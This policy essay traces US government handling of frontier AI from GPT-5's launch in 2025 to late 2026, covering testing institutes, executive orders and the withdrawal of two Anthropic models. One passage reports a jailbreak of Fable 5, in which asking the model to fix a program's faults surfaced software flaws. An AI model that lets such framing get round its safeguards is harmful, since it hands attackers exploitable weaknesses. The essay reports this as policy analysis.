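The British forecasters showed no sign of having lost faith in AI. Two White House advisers, however, took the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as evidence against the more alarming forecasts. Eight months later, the administration was hurrying to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. The order of these events fits the overcorrection claim, but most of the decisions that left the US government short of testers and legal powers came before GPT-5.

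### A disappointing model on an unbroken trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman had compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, recalled a few days later. Altman promoted the launch with a picture of the Death Star from Star Wars, according to The Week.

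GPT-5's launch went badly. The router, a program that chooses which of GPT-5's models answers each request, malfunctioned, and OpenAI had removed older models that people liked. Within days, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, according to Newport's New Yorker article *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and OpenAI restored it. Newport asked whether AI would stay about as good as it was for some time. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* collected harsher verdicts, including that of Meta's François Fleuret, who saw a plateau and thought that "just scaling up is coming to an end".

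That conclusion assumed that GPT-5 was a scaled-up model. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI had increased the computing used for pre-training about 100-fold with each new number, but it did not do so for GPT-5. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its predecessor. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as working through problems in steps. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, better post-training allows a model with $20 million of pre-training to match one with $200 million, if each also has $2 million of post-training.

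GPT-4.5 was better evidence for people who doubted scaling than GPT-5 was. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5, so OpenAI may have hoped for more from it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) blamed the backlash against GPT-5 on the number in its name and on Altman's talk of superintelligence, since the model continued the steady improvement of the previous two or three years.

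METR's measurements support Evans. GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 2 hours 17 minutes, a record for a language model. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend"; the long-term trend was a doubling about every seven months.

One model's result can't establish much about a trend, though. In November METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged that to be on trend as well. Growth at the long-term rate would have produced about 3 hours 10 minutes by then, and no growth since GPT-5 would have left the figure at 2 hours 17 minutes, but both are well inside the range. The case against a slowdown in August 2025 therefore rested on six years of measurements, with GPT-5 adding one consistent point.

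METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. When an AI agent attempted some of the same tasks, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. An official who read this could fairly doubt how useful AI was at the time, but the results were not evidence that AI had stopped improving. In the week after GPT-5's launch, an OpenAI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

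### Sacks's "best case scenario"

On 9 August, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post in full. He argued that the best models instead had similar scores, that their makers kept overtaking one another, and that each model was developing its own strengths. In his view, no single company or government could control the technology, because five large American companies were competing. Because AI still needed people to set its goals and check its output, he thought predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

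In the post, Sacks praised strong improvements in quality and price, and did not claim that AI had stalled. He also wrote that the race "could change" and that there was no guarantee the competition would last. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* summarised the main point as being about power, since several good models make it less likely that one will dominate. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks, though he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5.

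Sacks was right that close competition is evidence against a take-off led by one company, but it was weak evidence in 2025. Suppose an official gave such a take-off a 20% chance, and thought that if it was coming, there was a 10% chance the leader would already have pulled ahead by August 2025. Seeing no such lead should lower the official's estimate of a take-off from 20% to about 18%. Competition also does little to make a dangerous capability safer, because officials have to prepare for five releases if five companies can each build a model that breaks into computers.

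Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further. In a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, he called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". If he meant this literally, it was an overcorrection, because one modest release could not prove the idea wrong when most forecast dates for AGI were still years away.

Altman told Congress in 2023 that releasing better models step by step gives institutions time to adjust. Transformer thought this approach had mostly worked. It warned that week about a false sense of security because it feared that a release that looked like a failure would undo some of that adjustment. Mowshowitz quoted a policy specialist in Washington who said "tons of people who barely use AI" had been asking them what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

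### Which came first

The administration had made its main decisions on AI safety before any of this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance says in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future |
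| May 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds an export rule that would have covered AI models |
| June 2025 | The department renames the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order to weaken state AI laws |
| January 2026 | Congress approves up to $10 million to expand CAISI |

The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. After GPT-5, the Financial Times quoted analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to selling American chips and models abroad. Although Mowshowitz feared that the reaction to GPT-5 would mislead Washington, he denied that it had caused this policy. He replied that "causation doesn't run backwards in time", since officials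 had chosen that course months earlier.

In the eight months after GPT-5, officials are not known to have cited slow progress as a reason for any decision on staff, budgets or testing. CAISI's funding did not fall. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that Congress approved $55 million for AI research and measurement at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in addition to the money for CAISI.

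US policy stayed much the same after the weak release of GPT-5 and after several much stronger models came out the following autumn, which suggests that disappointment with GPT-5 was not holding the policy in place. In January 2026 Sacks told an audience in Davos that a "fit of pessimism" and too many state laws could lose America the AI race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*.

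Officials mostly gave other reasons for doing little. They feared losing the race with China, and they suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to hurt their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks on a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to hurt competitors. Under the cost-loss rule, someone who thinks safety testing could make the country lose its lead will put the cost of preparing so high that they decline to prepare even for a fairly likely danger. GPT-5's reception probably made this position easier to defend, but the evidence that it changed anyone's decision is weak.

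### From the bank meeting to the cancelled signing

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure the banks knew the model could find and exploit software flaws and were protecting their systems. The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those invited. Anthropic had told officials about Mythos before announcing it, which explains how they could respond the same day. Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) described the episode as a sign of how far regulators lagged behind the latest models.

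The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models. Platformer describes one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's products while another tried to get agencies access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to search Microsoft's software for flaws.

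By early May Sacks had left his post for a seat on a presidential advisory council, and the administration was considering reviews of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said companies should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done since 2024. Mythos was not the only cause of the change. A source told Axios that one plan for Pentagon-led testing was already in preparation before the model appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*).

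The White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary reviews would turn into compulsory licences and slow American companies. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. A few days earlier, more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had asked for compulsory testing.

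Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancelled draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without a settled procedure, the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

### The June order

Trump signed a very similar order twelve days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to strengthen their own computer defences and set up a clearing house for software flaws. It also told them to design, by 1 August, a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", meaning the most capable new models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted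 partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The leaked May draft had allowed 90 days. The difference matters for staffing as well as for speed. If λ models arrive each month and each stays under review for T months, the average number under review at once is

L = λT

Neil Chilson, a policy specialist whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, CAISI would have been reviewing six models at any time with a 90-day window, and two with a 30-day window. Thirty days is long enough for at least some tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one to two weeks as the minimum for measuring one model's time horizon, though METR already has its tasks and software.

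The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order Trump had revoked. It adds that the order provided no new money and did not define its key term, "covered frontier model".

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger measure. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer.

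Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its faults. Anthropic says this had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon.

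Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how serious the jailbreak was. The procedure is easier to judge. Anthropic says the US government had taken part in weeks of testing of Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials had some test results. But they had not decided in advance what result would justify a recall, and Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for that reason.

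Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the models' return to 1 July. Customers had been without them for 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed under pressure and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

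### Testers, leadership and law

By May, the government's CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank cited by Goldman, found that CAISI was underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. In April, officials had dismissed its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, after a few days in the job. They said they did so because nobody had told them about the appointment. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

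Nobody was clearly in charge. Bessent took the lead on Mythos, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. He thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Fall and Cairncross holding separate technical meetings in Washington in June, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, discussed access to advanced models with other governments.

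The legal basis for the June directive was weak. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. A foreign customer might use a model to produce such technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that Commerce Department guidance does not count possible access to outputs that don't exist yet. The department might instead have controlled the models themselves, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that contained the category for doing so. Even that rule might not have been enough, because it covered a trained model's weights, which customers never receive when they use a model like Fable over the internet. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that compulsory reviews would need either a law the June order did not invoke or a new one from Congress.

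Disbelief explains only some of these gaps. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, made the most direct accusation. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted, that because officials had dismissed the risks, there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Disbelief plausibly explains the lack of staff. It less clearly explains the lack of money, because Congress had also offered up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, when the White House took the risks seriously. The lack of legal power also predates the disbelief. Biden's order required companies to report test results but gave officials no way to block a model, and Congress had never passed a law that did.

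Keeping Biden's order would probably not have given the government much earlier warning of Mythos, since Anthropic shared information voluntarily. But it might have left the government with more experienced staff and a tested routine for using what companies reported. The lack of such a routine caused the clearest harm, to Anthropic and its customers. There is no public evidence that the government's lack of preparation allowed an attacker to do serious damage in the United States in those months.

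### Overreaction and rivalry

Several critics see the controls of 2026 as the real mistake. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that they would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had argued in May that voluntary testing at CAISI was enough and that any power to hold back models would become a political weapon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the June order had made approval compulsory in practice, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Others welcomed the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* said its plan to measure dangerous capabilities was a better foundation than Biden's order.

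Underpreparation and overreaction can occur together, and Khan accused the administration of both. An agency with trained testers and a published threshold can respond to a reported jailbreak by checking it, requesting a fix or limiting one feature. Without such testers and a threshold, officials who feared the worst had few options besides doing nothing or withdrawing the model. The American missile estimates swung similarly, but the officials of 2026 were also responding to a real improvement in AI.

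Rivalry explains much of the timing. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf clash between Bessent and Cairncross that began soon after Mythos appeared. The cancelled ceremony is the best evidence for this view. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the shorter review period was the only major difference between the May draft and the June order. What was known about AI did not change enough in twelve days to explain why Trump rejected the draft and signed the order, and the balance of influence around him is a better explanation.

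Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the administration acted at all. Bessent and Cairncross were both in office in 2025, but neither publicly pressed for reviews of new models that year. The main change in April was Mythos, although the departure of Sacks, the most prominent opponent of reviews, makes its effect harder to isolate. Hostility to Anthropic may have influenced the June directive, as Transformer suspected, but two weeks later the administration also put pressure on OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel.

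### December 2026

The administration met its August deadline but did not publish the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only", and Lawfare's October analysis also described it as a licensing system in practice.

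CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration removed "safety" from the title in 2025 and has now added "super intelligence", which Krishnan and Sacks thought people were worrying about too much. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. The NSA's test for dangerous models remains classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the government now rates the danger too high or too low.
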